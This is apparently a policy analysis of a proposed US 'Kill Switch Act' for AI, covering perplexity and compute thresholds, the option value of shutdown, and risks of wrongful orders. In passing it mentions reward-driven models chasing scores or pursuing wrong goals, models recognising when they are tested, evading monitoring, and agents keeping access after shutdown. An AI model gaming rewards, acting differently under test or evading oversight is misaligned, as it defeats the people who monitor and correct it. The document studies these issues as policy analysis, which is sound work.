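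A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which has a capability score 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.

Kaplan also expects companies to game the measure. For example, a company might save some of its best training text until after the measurement. Even companies that follow the rule honestly would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. In Anthropic's automated tests, its models with more pretraining have shown less misaligned behaviour, which makes a limit on pretraining look even less attractive. But Kaplan cautions that these results are hard to interpret because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

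A limit on perplexity alone is better seen as a way to delay AI progress than to stop it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates the delay using models with published weights. At a fixed perplexity, their capability scores have risen about half as fast as those of the best such models overall. If the same held under a limit, progress that now takes a year would take about 23 months, with a plausible range of 16 to 34. Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to the leading companies, especially if a limit pushed them to put all their effort into other kinds of training.

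OpenAI and Anthropic disagree less than this suggests. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and Pachocki accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI measured its figures on its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Kaplan would combine tests of finished models with direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, records of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and auditors based inside the companies. Gaming several measures is harder than gaming one. But somebody still has to decide what to do when the measures conflict, and companies under competitive pressure will be tempted to trust whichever one lets them continue.

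The Kill Switch Act also has a measurement problem. It applies to systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and many took far fewer. If a rented chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10²⁶ calculations cost about $140 million. On those assumptions, a model trained with fewer than about 7 × 10²⁵ calculations would fall outside the law unless the government also counted the computing power used in earlier experiments. The bill requires the secretary to update the definitions every year, which is probably the best remedy available.

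### Switches that are too costly to use

People may come to depend on an AI system so much that nobody dares to switch it off. In the tax office example, suppose stopping always works but the disruption does harm K. Waiting is then worth 5 − 0.2K, because the government has to stop the system in one case in five. Once K exceeds 15, the trial is no longer better than committing immediately. Once K exceeds 30, stopping does more harm than letting the unsafe system run, so the government would never stop it even though it could.

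Backup arrangements that cut K from 20 to 10 would raise the value of waiting from 1 to 3. The Kill Switch Act directs the secretary to take the risk to critical infrastructure into account and to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a system down, disable one capability or move users to an earlier version. But the secretary doesn't have to require any of these measures, and moving users to an earlier version helps only if that version doesn't have the same fault.

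Customers also have to prepare. ITPro reports that security companies advise them to list which business processes depend on which models, and to arrange alternatives for the most important ones. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, 79% had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. People who rely on an untested switch can make the same mistake as the officials who thought q was 0.9, so regular drills matter as much as the switch.

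### Copies that no order can reach

A shutdown order does not affect models that people have already downloaded. A critic quoted by Computer Weekly says the Kill Switch Act "controls providers, not crime", since criminals can run open or foreign models beyond the reach of any US order. Switching off an agent also does not revoke any access it has already gained to other people's systems.

This is correct, and no switch can solve it. But publishing a model's weights is the kind of irreversible step Arrow, Fisher and Henry had in mind, so the time to consider option value is before publication. A company can offer a model through its own servers for a few months, learn how people misuse it and then decide whether to release the weights. Once it releases them, q falls to zero for every copy outside its control. The bill does little to encourage such a delay. It seems not to cover a company that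 publishes weights but offers no hosted service, although the secretary must consider how companies make weights available when updating the definitions. Protecting weights from theft also preserves the option to stop a model, because theft can remove that option as completely as a deliberate release.

None of this affects foreign companies that release their models immediately. A domestic law would still cover the most capable American systems, which are the most likely to do something their developers can't predict.

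### Wrong orders and abuse of power

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) raises the concern that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to one incident, but that incident can't have prompted the draft on Lieu's website. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and eight days before OpenAI did. The incident may still have won the bill attention.

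Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues more convincingly in the same article that the government is unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly in a real emergency and is "far more likely" to use it wrongly. He also expects companies to treat the legal minimum as enough and stop competing to be safer. The critic in Computer Weekly adds that a shutdown mechanism at every major AI company would attract criminals, who might steal it, fake a shutdown order or demand a ransom.

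Wrongful shutdowns reduce the value of waiting. If the government permanently stops a safe system with probability f, the expected value of waiting falls by 8f. If stopping an unsafe system always works, waiting is better than committing as long as f is below 37.5%. If stopping works only 70% of the time, f has to be below 15%, so people should tolerate fewer wrongful shutdowns when the shutdown mechanism is less reliable.

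Shutdowns are easier to justify under this calculation if people can reverse them. The bill would require a company that received a shutdown order to preserve the model's weights, so it could restart the system if the order was a mistake. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. The secretary would have to consult two other senior officials before issuing an order and report to Congress afterwards.

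These are real protections, but most of them apply after the shutdown, and the company has to obey while it appeals to the secretary. Nobody independent has to approve an order first. That is reasonable when hours matter, but much harder to justify a month later. The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and no test for when a system may restart. A government that wanted to punish a company could leave an order in place for as long as the courts allowed. A cautious official could do the same without bad intentions, because restarting a dangerous system would end their career and leaving a safe one off probably wouldn't. Congress could require the secretary to renew each order every few weeks and publish evidence each time that the danger remains.
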